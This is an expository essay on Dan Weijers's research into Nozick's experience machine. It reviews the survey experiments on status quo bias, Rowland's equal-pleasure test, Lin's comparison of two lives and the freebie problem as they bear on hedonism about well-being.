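# Dan Weijers on the experience machine, simulated lives and AI companions

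## Nozick's experience machine and the case against hedonism

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they want while they believe it is really happening. Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a few pages of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked whether we would plug into such a machine for life. He thought we would not, and that our refusal shows that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. For decades, most philosophers of well-being took the example to refute hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it.

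Dan Weijers, a philosopher at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, is one of the people who reopened the debate over whether Nozick's experience machine refutes hedonism. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he listed more than two dozen authors who had stated or implied that the machine is a knockdown refutation, and argued that bias and irrelevant worries distort the judgments they relied on.

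### The machine in 1974 and 1989

In the 1974 version, "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank so that they believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Users pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. They do not know they are in the tank while they are there. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after others, and Nozick told his readers to ignore who would service the machines.

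These details are meant to remove reasons for refusing that are unrelated to the value of reality. Nozick tightened them in *The Examined Life* (1989). The choice is now for the rest of one's life, with no breaks. The user forgets having entered, and an optional random device adds uncertainty for anyone who likes surprises. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers this later version because some people who turned down the 1974 machine in Weijers's survey said that coming out every two years would be depressing.

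Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. First, we want to do certain things, and we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob". Nozick claims there is no answer to whether such a person is brave, kind or witty, which is why he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines its user to a world no deeper than people can build, while many people want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thought this explained why arguments over psychoactive drugs get so heated, since some people see the drugs as small experience machines and others see them as a way to reach what the machine shuts out.

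Nozick considered whether further machines could supply what the experience machine lacks. He imagined a transformation machine that turns us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, and a result machine that produces in the world any result we would have produced. He did not think anyone would use the transformation machine and then happily plug into the experience machine. All these machines disturbed him because they live our lives for us.

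Nozick's 1989 book has an example without a tank, which is perhaps his most persuasive. In it, your child has a life full of satisfaction, all of it resting on deceptions she never detects. The critics who praise her work snicker at it in private, her partner has secret affairs, and her children detest her. Few parents would call this a wonderful life, however good it feels. She takes pleasure in being loved because she thinks she is loved, and she wants that to be true. A desire to feel in touch with reality does not explain this preference, since the machine could supply that feeling too.

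### The theory under attack

Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it, and they call this kind of value "prudential". Hedonism here means prudential hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person and pain the only thing bad in itself. In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, a doctoral thesis that Weijers supervised, Buscicchi (2021) distinguishes this theory from psychological hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and pain motivate us, and from the everyday picture of a hedonist as someone who selfishly chases thrills and ignores the consequences. A prudential hedonist can accept long-term planning and spiritual discipline, provided they bring pleasure.

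Hedonism is the best-known mental state theory of well-being. Mental state theories hold that only a person's mental states directly affect their well-being. A mental state theorist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life better, but would say it does so only through its effects on the winner's mind. Another such theory holds that people fare well when they believe they are getting what they want, whether or not they are. Hawkins (2016) notes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many people assume Nozick's example refutes every mental state theory.

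What is good for a person can also differ from what is morally right. A father who abandons his children to plug in may do something terrible and still have a life that is better for him. Hedonism about well-being concerns only how good his life is for him, so "I have responsibilities to others" is no objection to it. This is why Nozick stipulated that everyone could plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, it is doubtful that readers can set their moral concerns aside when asked.

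### From a preference to a value

Nozick never laid his argument out in premises. Weijers and Vanessa Schouten did so in 2013, and Weijers and Nicholls (2018) present that reconstruction as possibly the best version of the argument. A slightly shortened version follows.

1. Judged only by how it feels from the inside, a life in the machine would be much better than a life in reality. (The thought experiment stipulates this.)
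2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say that they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to these people in itself.
4. The best explanation of reality's mattering to them in itself is that it has prudential value in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure and pain, as felt from the inside, has prudential value or disvalue in itself.
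6. So it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation. It relies twice on the rule that it is rational to believe a hypothesis if it is the best explanation of something we observe. A bolder argument would deduce the value of reality from the fact that most people value it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that argument as invalid. Most people value wealth too, but it does not follow that someone indifferent to money is making a mistake. The version by Weijers and Schouten avoids this invalid step, but its premises, even if true, do not guarantee its conclusion as those of a valid deduction would. A critic who finds a better explanation of the survey results than "reality matters" can accept the results and still reject the conclusion.

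Critics can challenge step 2, 3 or 4. If people turn the machine down out of fear or habit, the preference in step 2 is real but step 3 fails. If a more careful scenario produces no large majority for reality, step 2 fails too. Weijers and Nicholls make both charges. A critic could also accept that people care about reality for its own sake but deny step 4. Bramble (2016) describes two such attempts in *The Experience Machine*. Roger Crisp suggests that caring about honesty and authenticity helped early humans to survive and reproduce. Matthew Silverstein thinks we come to want contact with reality because wanting it tends to make us happy. On either account, people would care about reality whether or not it was good for them.

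Bramble himself reads Nozick as making a short deductive argument: plugging in would not be best for a person, hedonism entails that it would be, so hedonism is false. The question "would you plug in?" only helps the reader see that the first claim is true. If Bramble is right, evidence that people *choose* badly does little harm to the argument, because Nozick could admit that we refuse out of irrational fear and still insist that the life in the tank does not look best. The 1989 text supports this reading, since Nozick there calls the matter "a question of value" and holds that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it. The 1974 text is less clear, and Bramble reports that Fred Feldman disagrees with him, finding in it only a psychological claim about what we care about.

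But this reading leaves the problem largely unsolved, because the claim that life in the tank is not best is itself an intuition, and whatever distorts our choices might distort it too. Bramble accepts this possibility, but he asks the critics to explain how a desire or a fear would distort a judgment about what is good for people in general.

### Starting inside the machine

The most discussed rival explanation is status quo bias, which Weijers, following Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, defines as an inappropriate preference for things to remain the same. Psychologists have found considerable evidence for it. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap, but only about 10% did. In a study of electricity customers, one group had reliable but expensive power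 and another had cheaper, less reliable power. Offered six combinations of price and reliability, 60% of one group and 58% of the other preferred the one they already had, while just 6% of each wanted what the other group had. A common explanation is that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size.

Nozick's question is prone to this bias because it asks readers to give up the life they know for one they have never tried. But a preference for reality would produce the same answer, because reality is the status quo for Nozick's readers. Weijers uses Bostrom and Ord's reversal test to separate the two explanations, making the rejected option the starting point. If people stay out of the machine because reality matters to them, then people who find themselves inside should want to leave. If they would rather stay put in both cases, the starting point must partly explain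 their choices. Adam Kolber had proposed a reversed machine of this sort in 1994.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) turned the idea into a survey. He asked students to imagine that a Mr. Smith comes to their door with the bad news that their brain has been in an experience machine all along, by mistake. They can stay connected, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real life. About 24 undergraduates with no background in philosophy read each version of the story, according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*. The versions differed in what Mr. Smith revealed about life outside. In the table, the first three rows follow The Chronicle of Higher Education, and the last follows *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022), a student essay that reprints the story.

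| Life outside the machine | Stay connected | Return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Not described | 46% | 54% |
| "Not at all like" life so far | 59% | 41% |

The Monaco row is the most interesting because the life outside the machine is both real and apparently more pleasant. A hedonist and a follower of Nozick would therefore both expect people to leave, but half chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been experiencing, whether virtual or real, so their reaction to Nozick's machine is not evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

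Writers on the experience machine often quote the figure of 13% choosing reality as if it were the result of the reversed experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, gives it without mentioning that it comes from the prison version alone. That version is a poor test of Nozick's claim, because someone can value reality a great deal and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell, and Nozick had set aside comparisons with "extremely dire alternatives". In the undescribed version, which is much closer to his question, 54% chose reality.

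De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original scenario, so his study can't show how far 54% is below the usual result. Weijers later gave that scenario to his own students, and about 84% chose reality. In his 2013 paper he compares that figure with De Brigard's 13%, but warns that differences between the two samples may explain part of the gap. It would have been fairer to compare it with the 54% from the version that doesn't describe real life, which would still leave a gap of about 30 points.

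The groups were also very small. With 24 students per version, each answer changed the result by about four percentage points. The Monaco and undescribed versions differed by a single answer, and the undescribed version differed by about three from the one with an unfamiliar life outside. Weijers also reports the philosopher Basil Smith's objections that De Brigard said too little about his procedure and that the reversed story handles relationships differently from Nozick's. Even allowing for these problems, Weijers thinks that status quo bias had a real influence. Rowland (2017) points out a deeper limit in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. The machine is the status quo in De Brigard's stories, so the bias now favors staying in it. Reversing the scenario can show that the starting point matters, but not what people would choose without one.

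De Brigard still holds this view. In his latest statement of it, a short chapter in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he adds risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason why people might refuse Nozick's offer, and points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfillment in simulated experiences. His survey does not support a claim as strong as the title's. About half of his students were willing to leave everything they knew for a reality they had been told nothing about, and some of those who stayed may have had sensible reasons, such as caution about an unknown life or attachment to the people in this one. A preference for the status quo is a bias only if it is inappropriate, and De Brigard's percentages do not show how much of the students' preference was inappropriate.

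## Weijers's experiments on bias in the judgment

### Why intuitions hide their causes

Weijers first argued for status quo bias without a survey of his own. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, which he submitted in 2010, he starts from how people judge imaginary cases. They rely partly on deliberate reasoning, which is slow, conscious and limited to a few considerations at a time, and partly on intuition, which Weijers explains using a neurobiological account by Woodward and Allman. When people meet something new, their brains match it against past experience, predict what will happen next, and value the prediction by how similar events turned out. People are aware only of the result, which they experience as a gut feeling. They can notice that the machine makes them uneasy, but they can't tell by introspection which part of the story is responsible.

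Weijers thinks that bare examples, which philosophers often use to keep out irrelevant details, end up letting them in. The brain matches a bare story to the nearest real experiences, which add details the story left out and may even contradict it where it is unrealistic. For example, Nozick's machine never fails, but every reader has used machines that crash. Knowing about biases gives little protection either. Weijers notes that even social psychologists who are well aware of the self-serving bias rate themselves as more moral than average.

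Introspection can't settle what causes an intuition, so Weijers changes the story and checks whether the verdict changes. In his "Trip to Reality", you attend a weekend conference on the experience machine, where a woman tells you that you are inside one. She offers you a blue pill that takes you to reality and a red pill that sends you back with no memory of having left. You take the blue one out of curiosity. Reality is much like the world you know, but duller and less enjoyable. Nearly all your friends and family are in machines or don't exist. You find your father, but a few conversations show that he isn't the man you know as Dad. You can take the red pill, or throw it away and make the best of reality.

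Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in the Trip to Reality than in Nozick's version, but he bases this on his experience of presenting the two stories and gives no counts. The figures he cites come from De Brigard's small study. He concludes that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, and that nothing important is missing from this explanation. The Trip to Reality can't support so strong a conclusion, because life in its machine is more pleasant than life outside, and the machine is the only place where you can be with the people you know. A hedonist, someone who cares most about family and someone who simply dislikes change would all take the red pill.

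Weijers agrees that people would be sensible to refuse a real experience machine without the strongest evidence that it was safe. But Nozick stipulated that his machine was safe, so this risk shouldn't affect their answers to the thought experiment. Weijers is more critical of Nozick for telling readers that their relatives can plug in too, because this invites them to worry about forcing a huge decision on everyone they love. He thinks Nozick should simply have told readers to ignore their obligations, though he adds in a footnote that people couldn't follow such an instruction when judging intuitively. This raises a difficulty for his own later surveys, which include such an instruction.

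A reviewer pointed out that people might go back to the machine in the Trip to Reality out of a rational attachment to their relationships there. Weijers accepts this and calls it "great news" for hedonists. It helps them less than he suggests, because someone who goes back for the sake of particular people, and not for the pleasure of their company, is not choosing as a hedonist would.

### Cleaning up Nozick's text

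Weijers tested his ideas properly in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* On 15 August 2012 he surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios, ticked a choice and explained it briefly. Answers were anonymous, and Weijers left out anyone who had taken part in an earlier version. Six of the scenarios form a series that starts with Nozick's 1974 text and changes it step by step. The last is Stranger NSQ, short for "no status quo".

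| Scenario | Main change | Favored the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's version | None | about 16% |
| Self | Cleaner wording | 34.2% |
| Friend | The choice is a friend's | 43.2% |
| Cousin | The choice is a cousin's | 45.5% |
| Stranger | The choice is a stranger's | 52.4% |
| Stranger NSQ | The stranger has spent half his life in a machine | 54.5% |

Students' reasons for refusing Nozick's machine indicate what the cleaner wording had to remove. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's version, 66 chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found imaginative resistance in 34% of these refusals, meaning that the student had not accepted something the story stipulates. Some worried that the machine would malfunction or fail to deliver the promised bliss. Others overlooked that life in the machine would seem unpredictable and surprising to its user. Another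 10% of the refusals showed overactive imagination, meaning that the student reacted to features the story doesn't contain. A further 9% of the students who refused disliked coming out every two years, and 8 students gave no informative reason.

The new wording deals with these worries one at a time. Rowland reprints the full text of Stranger NSQ, whose description of the machine is mostly the same as in the other new scenarios. It leaves out the tank and the electrodes and makes the move permanent, so nobody has to come out. Respondents imagine that they have already tried a machine, which makes it less strange, and that it gave them an "unpredictable rollercoaster ride" of experiences, so boredom is no reason to refuse. Inside, they still felt as if they were making their own decisions and sometimes facing grief, which addresses the worry that a life of bliss would be shallow. The machine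 always works and does not shorten life. Respondents then judge what would be best for the person choosing, ignoring the effects on family, friends and society.

Weijers coded students' answers that the machine was "scary or unnatural" as overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it, so a student who gives this answer may have understood the example. The objection is right about "unnatural", but it affects at most the 10% of refusals in that category.

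The coding alone also doesn't eliminate the majority for reality. Imaginative resistance and overactive imagination account for about 29 of the 66 refusals. Without them, about 37 of the remaining 50 students, or roughly three in four, still chose reality. This assumes that all 13 students who chose the machine had read the story correctly, and excluding any who hadn't would increase the share choosing reality.

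Weijers's earlier paper raises a deeper problem, which is that if people can't see what causes their intuitions, they may be inventing the reasons they write down. Weijers accepts this, but replies that the reasons match what philosophers had predicted, and that students who made up a reason may partly balance those who couldn't put the real cause into words. It is more informative to remove the alleged mistakes and see whether people choose differently. With the cleaner wording, and with the choice still about the student's own life, support for the machine rose from 16% to 34%.

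### Where the 38 points come from

Support for the machine was 38 percentage points higher in Stranger NSQ than in Nozick's version. The cleaner wording accounts for about 18 of those points, judging for a stranger instead of oneself for another 18, and the stranger's half-and-half life for 2. The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.008 and 0.015, while the third has a p-value of 0.457. A p-value here is the probability of a gap at least this large, in the same direction, if the scenarios made no difference.

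In Stranger NSQ, a man named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. He must now choose one for good, and he will forget having chosen. Either life will be very different from the respondent's own. The story also favors the machine, since nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened there and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. Even so, the results for Stranger NSQ and the plain Stranger version differ by only 2 points. The status quo explanation doesn't easily account for such a small difference, because the half-and-half life is the feature that most directly neutralizes the status quo.

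Weijers could reply that judging for a stranger had already weakened the pull of the respondents' own lives, so the half-and-half life had little bias left to remove. That is plausible, but it means that most of the evidence for status quo bias comes from asking people to judge for a stranger, not from the balanced starting point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names status quo bias as the best explanation of the changed answers, but leaves out the 18 points that came from rewording alone.

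Weijers had found a larger effect in 2011, when he tried both stranger scenarios on first-year philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. In the half-and-half version, 75 of 124 students (60%) favored the machine, against 45 of 93 (48%) in the plain version (p = 0.051). The relevant texts differed from those of 2012 only in that people in the 2011 machine really made autonomous decisions, whereas in 2012 they only felt as if they did. This made the later machine less attractive, which could explain why support fell by 6 points in the half-and-half version, but not why it rose by 4 in the plain version. Pooling the two runs gives 58% against 50%. The half-and-half life may well have a modest effect, but the evidence for it is weak.

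Weijers gives a different breakdown in his 2018 slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. He credits 16 points to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to the stranger and 12 to neutralizing the status quo, for a total of 40. He doesn't say which data these figures come from. The 12 points for the status quo match the gap in 2011, but the slides give a p-value of 0.025 instead of 0.051. They also give the half-and-half life six times the effect it had in 2012.

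Rowland's figure of 82 for the size of the last group also needs correcting, because Weijers reports 77 respondents for Stranger NSQ. The percentage agrees with Weijers, since 42 of 77 is 54.5% and no whole number out of 82 produces that figure. The version with 82 respondents is plain Stranger, in which 43 chose the machine.

### Judging for a stranger

Much therefore depends on whether judging for a stranger removes a bias or changes the question. The stranger scenario is based on the idea that people decide more rationally when they are detached from the person whose life is at stake. The intermediate scenarios fit this idea, since support for the machine rises from oneself to a friend, a cousin and then a stranger. Weijers changed only a few words to produce them. In the Friend version, respondents also imagine that they will never tell the friend their opinion, so they needn't worry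 about giving bad advice. However, the differences between successive scenarios are small, and with about 80 students in a group, chance can easily move a result by ten points.

Bramble gives the best reason for thinking that the question stays the same. He treats our own choice as only a prompt, so he thinks we can ask directly whether plugging in would be best for ourselves, a loved one or a complete stranger. He says most people answer no when they ask themselves this. Weijers's students were asked almost exactly this question, about a machine that never fails, and roughly half said yes. Bramble can't dismiss the result as a finding about irrational choices, because the students were judging what was best for someone else.

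The argument Weijers built with Schouten differs because it starts from what people prefer for themselves. A student who wants a real life for herself might still choose the machine for Boris, since she doesn't know what he cares about and pleasure seems a safe thing to wish for a stranger. Her answer would reflect caution about other people's values and leave her own preference for reality unchanged.

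Hedonism applies to everyone alike, so if it were true and the students had judged only well-being, it should have made no difference whose life they were considering. The 18-point gap suggests that something else influenced at least one of the groups. Students judging for themselves may have been irrationally attached to their own lives, or those judging for Boris may have had little interest in his ideals. A critic of hedonism could add that a person's well-being depends partly on what that person cares about, so the two groups could differ without either being mistaken. The survey results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

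The Self version avoids this problem, and 66% of the students who read it chose reality. This version seems to be the fairest comparison with Nozick's original. The result suggests that irrelevant worries considerably inflated the majority for reality, but that a clear majority still choose reality when they judge their own lives.

### The students and the statistics

Weijers's respondents were all first-year students, and he found no statistically significant difference between philosophy and marketing students on any scenario. He argues that students may be fairly typical of other people, because 71% of Basil Smith's more varied group in two countries chose the machine in a reversed scenario, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students in a similar one. That comparison is indirect, since neither man was testing Weijers's scenarios. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a better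 defense, which is that the surveys need only cast doubt on what philosophers had assumed about people's intuitions, and they can do that without representing humanity. It also reports Guido Löhr's 2018 finding that philosophers misread these scenarios about as often as laypeople. He found imaginative failures in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

Most of Weijers's p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and so give p-values about half as large as two-tailed tests would. He acknowledges that they assume a direction. He had no reason to expect one when he compared the two groups of students, so he thought a two-tailed test was probably right there, and the smallest p-value rose from 0.143 to 0.229. He did have a prediction for the scenarios, because each change was supposed to remove a reason for refusing.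 The choice of test makes little difference to the main results, because the p-values for the cleaner wording and the stranger would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if doubled.

Weijers explains the p-values less carefully. He writes that a p-value of 0.457 makes us "nearly 55% confident" that the difference is not a product of chance. But subtracting a p-value from one doesn't give that confidence, because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that any difference is due to chance. A value of 0.457 means that the survey gives almost no evidence of a difference.

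He concludes, more modestly than the paper's title suggests, that philosophers who want to use an experience machine to assess mental state theories should use Stranger NSQ, and that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against those theories. A hedonist would not predict a nearly even split either, given how much more pleasant the machine has been for Boris. In his doctoral thesis, *Hedonism and Happiness in Theory and Practice*, completed in 2012 and put online later, Weijers (2021) likewise concludes only that the machine gives no good reason to believe that hedonism is false.

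Weijers and Nicholls draw stronger conclusions from these results in their 2018 slides, *Freebie Problem*. They say that no "vast majority" favours reality in clean scenarios, and that diminishing the status quo "massively changes" people's judgments. The first claim depends on where a vast majority begins, which they admit is arbitrary. The second is hard to reconcile with the 2012 result, in which the half-and-half life added 2 points.

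### Scoring the thought experiment

When Weijers explained to his wife how he kept testing and adjusting the scenario, she said it sounded as if he was manipulating it until he got the result he wanted. He tells the story in *Deconstructive Replication*, a set of slides with Peter Unger (Weijers and Unger 2017) that proposes a method to meet the objection. Researchers test the original scenario, ask people to justify their answers, and use the justifications to decide what to change, preferably one thing at a time. They then test the new version in the same way. A score for how well each scenario suits its respondents is meant to show whether the change was an improvement, regardless of its effect on how many people choose the machine.

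To get the score, coders sort the answers into nine categories. Only the category of useful responses, whose reasons fit both the choice and the question, counts in favor of the scenario and its audience. The other eight count against the scenario, the respondents, or both.

| Type of answer | Blame falls on |
|---|---|
| Reasonable resistance, such as not wanting to force one's family to plug in | Scenario |
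| Reasonable rejection, such as objecting to a false choice | Scenario |
| Malicious answer, misunderstanding, or a reason that fits the opposite choice | Respondents |
| Imaginative resistance, overactive imagination, or no reason given | Half on each |

By this measure, the Self version improved on Nozick's. Counting only imaginative resistance, overactive imagination and reasonable resistance, Weijers and Unger put the share of unsuitable answers at 39% or more for Nozick's version and 23% or more for Self. In a trial with a different thought experiment, useful responses rose from 51% of 41 answers to 83% of 29 after a rewrite.

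The method gives coders a good deal of power, particularly since Weijers and Unger would mostly discard unsuitable answers before counting votes. In one of their examples, an option rose from 51% of 43 answers to 100% of the 15 that remained. They say researchers should not code their own surveys and that two independent coders are better than one. These precautions would help with carelessness and wishful thinking, but less with disagreements about which reasons are legitimate. For example, they attribute an objection to having electrodes plugged into one's brain to overactive imagination, yet Nozick's text describes electrodes attached to the brain.

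Scoring people's reasons also can't detect the bias Weijers set out to find. Someone might refuse the machine out of attachment to the status quo but sincerely write that reality matters to them, and the coders would count that response as useful.

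## The case that reality still matters, and Weijers's reply

Even if Weijers had removed every bias from his final scenario, the result wouldn't show that people value only pleasure, because the machine offers Boris far more pleasure than reality does. Someone who thinks reality matters could still choose the machine for him because they think the extra pleasure matters more. Rowland, now Rach Cosker-Rowland, raised this objection in 2017 and ran a survey to test it.

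### More pleasure or only pleasure

Rowland calls this position "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". It holds that living in reality is good for us in itself, but that pleasure is better for us than any other good, so a very pleasant life in a machine is better for us than a much less pleasant real one. Rowland's example is someone who is alone and in constant pain, has achieved nothing and can escape only into a machine. You can think that reality is good for this person and still advise them to plug in. All of the 54.5% who chose the machine for Boris could hold this view and so reject hedonism.

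Rowland finds support for this view in De Brigard's survey, where far more students preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was a millionaire's life in Monaco. But this shows only that people care how pleasant their real life would be, and hedonists think that matters too. A hedonist with a strong attachment to the status quo might give the same answers.

Rowland's own survey is better evidence. Its 81 respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and read a version of the Boris story in which half of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and half in reality. Boris will be equally happy in either life, but he will die if he chooses neither, so he can't carry on as before. Seventy-three respondents (90%) chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought, contrary to the story, that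 the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Support for the machine was therefore about 45 points lower than in Weijers's survey, a bigger difference than the 38 points between Nozick's version and Stranger NSQ. Some of the 45-point difference may be due to different respondents or other changes in wording, since Rowland also dropped the "rollercoaster ride". Equal pleasure is still the most likely cause of most of it.

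A convinced hedonist would answer that the two lives are equally good, but Rowland offered no such option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this mistake "severely undermines" the study. Rowland had already answered the objection in a footnote, which the encyclopedia doesn't mention. Respondents had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 indicated that it didn't matter which life Boris chose. Rowland adds that indifferent people should split about equally between the two options. If so, the eight votes for the machine suggest that at most about 16 people, or 20% of the sample, were indifferent.

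Weijers supervised the doctoral thesis of Lorenzo Buscicchi, who wrote the encyclopedia article, so the article is not an independent assessment of this dispute. Buscicchi is milder in the thesis, where he also calls the missing option a damaging flaw but accepts that few if any respondents would have used it and that most people probably do think the real life is better.

Researchers can also separate pleasure from reality by offering the pleasure without the simulated world. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with an "experience pill" and with a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. According to the encyclopedia, 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the experience pill. Pills are more familiar than brain machines, which may explain part of the difference. But the experience pill also lets people keep perceiving the world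 around them and changes only how they feel, perhaps as cocaine or amphetamines do.

For this reason, Buscicchi thinks the pill poses a different question. People offered the pill must choose between pleasure and feelings that suit their circumstances, but they don't have to give up reality. He is right that the 53% who accepted it didn't accept anything like Nozick's machine. But Nozick would also have expected this result, since more people accepted the pleasure when they could keep contact with the world. The figures don't show how much of the increase is due to that contact and how much to the familiarity of pills.

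### Two lives that feel the same

In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) compares two lives instead of asking whether someone would choose to enter the machine. The lives of A and B feel exactly the same from the inside, but A lives in reality and B lives in an experience machine. As Weijers and Nicholls present the case, nobody depends on B or cares about him.

1. A's life is better for A than B's life is for B.
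2. If hedonism is true, A's life is not better in this way.
3. So hedonism is false.

Lin says status quo bias does not affect the comparison, since neither A nor B changes lives. He also makes no claim about whether we would plug in, whether we should, or what we desire. This makes his argument similar to the short deductive one that Bramble finds in Nozick. A hedonist has to accept the second premise, since the two lives contain the same pleasure, so the dispute is about the first. Lin thinks the experience machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out.

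Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, had used a similar pair of lives in 2006. The person in reality writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries and shows courage and love, while the other only seems to. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that only the first life contributes something to the world. Readers may therefore judge it morally better and mistakenly conclude that it is better for the person who lives it. One could test this objection by describing a real life whose achievements benefit no one else.

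Morality is an even bigger problem in Shelly Kagan's story of a deceived businessman, which has the same structure. The businessman dies content, not knowing that his wife cheated on him and his partner was embezzling from the company. Buscicchi thinks readers are so repelled by the people around this man that they can't judge his well-being dispassionately. Lin's version at least avoids that problem, because the makers of Nozick's machine mean well.

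A hedonist might complain that Lin's first premise begs the question, since nobody can accept it and remain a hedonist. Lin replies that nobody can consistently accept the premises of any valid argument and deny its conclusion. The argument would beg the question only if people had no reason to accept the premise until they had rejected hedonism, but an intuition about the two lives may give them one.

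Hedonists can also try to explain the intuition away, as Silverstein does by tracing our desire for reality back to pleasure. Lin answers that this explanation wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. If evolution gave us our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it wouldn't follow that reproducing is what is really good for us. Similarly, pleasure could shape all our desires without being the only thing good for us.

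Since Lin relies on an intuition, it matters whose intuitions are reliable. Some philosophers argue that philosophers judge thought experiments better than laypeople do. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence against this. He gave both groups several versions of the experience machine. According to the encyclopedia, the philosophers also answered inconsistently and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. Some gave reasons they were supposed to ignore, such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

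Löhr's idea of consistency is questionable, however. He counts it as inconsistent to refuse the machine for oneself but recommend it to a stranger, yet this is reasonable if well-being depends partly on what each person cares about. The evidence on expertise in other thought experiments is mixed. In a later study, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), moral philosophers also fell for some misleading framings, but they did better than laypeople on others, including one where the wording switched between saving and killing. The researchers add that nobody could predict by reflection alone where philosophers would have the advantage. Lin therefore can't assume that an intuition is sound because philosophers share it.

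### The freebie problem

Weijers doesn't deny that most people prefer the real life when everything else is equal. In a 2018 talk, he and Georgia Nicholls argue that people should prefer it even if hedonism is very probably true. They call reality a "freebie" in such comparisons, since anyone who chooses the real life gets it without giving anything up. Reasonable people are never completely certain of a theory of well-being, so they should take the freebie in case reality is valuable. Their choice shows only that they think there is some chance, possibly a tiny one, that it is.

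Buscicchi compares this to choosing between a house and a house with health insurance. Almost everyone would take the insurance, but we would learn very little about how much they value it. To find out, we could offer them a big house without insurance or a medium-sized house with it. Those who took the smaller house would have given up something valuable for the insurance.

Weijers and Nicholls illustrate the problem with a real life and a machine life that both score 7 out of 10 for experiences, but score 9 and 1 respectively for reality. They also tentatively suggest that 95% might be a reasonable level of confidence in a theory of well-being. For example, someone might be 95% confident in hedonism and give the other 5% to a rival theory, on which well-being is the average of the scores for pleasure and reality. The expected score of a life is then 95% of its score on hedonism plus 5%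 of its score on the rival theory.

| Life | If hedonism is true | If the rival theory is true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, pleasure 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.05 |
| Machine, pleasure 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.85 |
| Machine, pleasure 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.25 | 7.34 |

This person should choose reality when the two lives are equally pleasant, but should switch to the machine once its pleasure is above about 7.2. If everyone in Rowland's survey had been like this person, all 81 should have chosen the real life, even though they would have been nearly certain that reality is worthless in itself.

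The figure of 7.2 depends on the assumption that a point of well-being on hedonism is worth the same as a point on the rival theory, and there is no obvious way to check this. If a point on the rival theory counted for ten times as much, the machine would need a pleasure score of about 8.7 to win. But the choice between equally pleasant lives doesn't depend on this assumption. Buscicchi points out that the real life does at least as well whichever theory is true, and better if reality has value.

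Weijers (2018), in *The freebie problem*, adds that if philosophers accepted comparisons of this kind, they would end up pluralists about every question of value. For example, Weijers and Nicholls consider the theory that only getting what you want makes your life go well. They imagine two people who get what they want equally often, one happy throughout life and the other unhappy. Even a firm believer in the theory should choose the happy life, so if such comparisons refute hedonism, they also refute one of its main rivals.

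This is a good reason to be suspicious of the method, but pluralism may be true. The method also rules out some candidates. Nobody would prefer one of two otherwise identical lives because the person living it had an odd number of hairs, and Weijers and Nicholls make an exception for freebies that aren't plausibly valuable.

### Hedging or valuing

The freebie problem is more damaging to Rowland's survey than to Lin's argument. Rowland asked what Boris should do, and a cautious hedonist has good reason to say he should choose reality, just as it makes sense to accept a free raffle ticket even if you don't think it will win. But Lin asks which life is better, and the same hedonist should answer that probably neither is.

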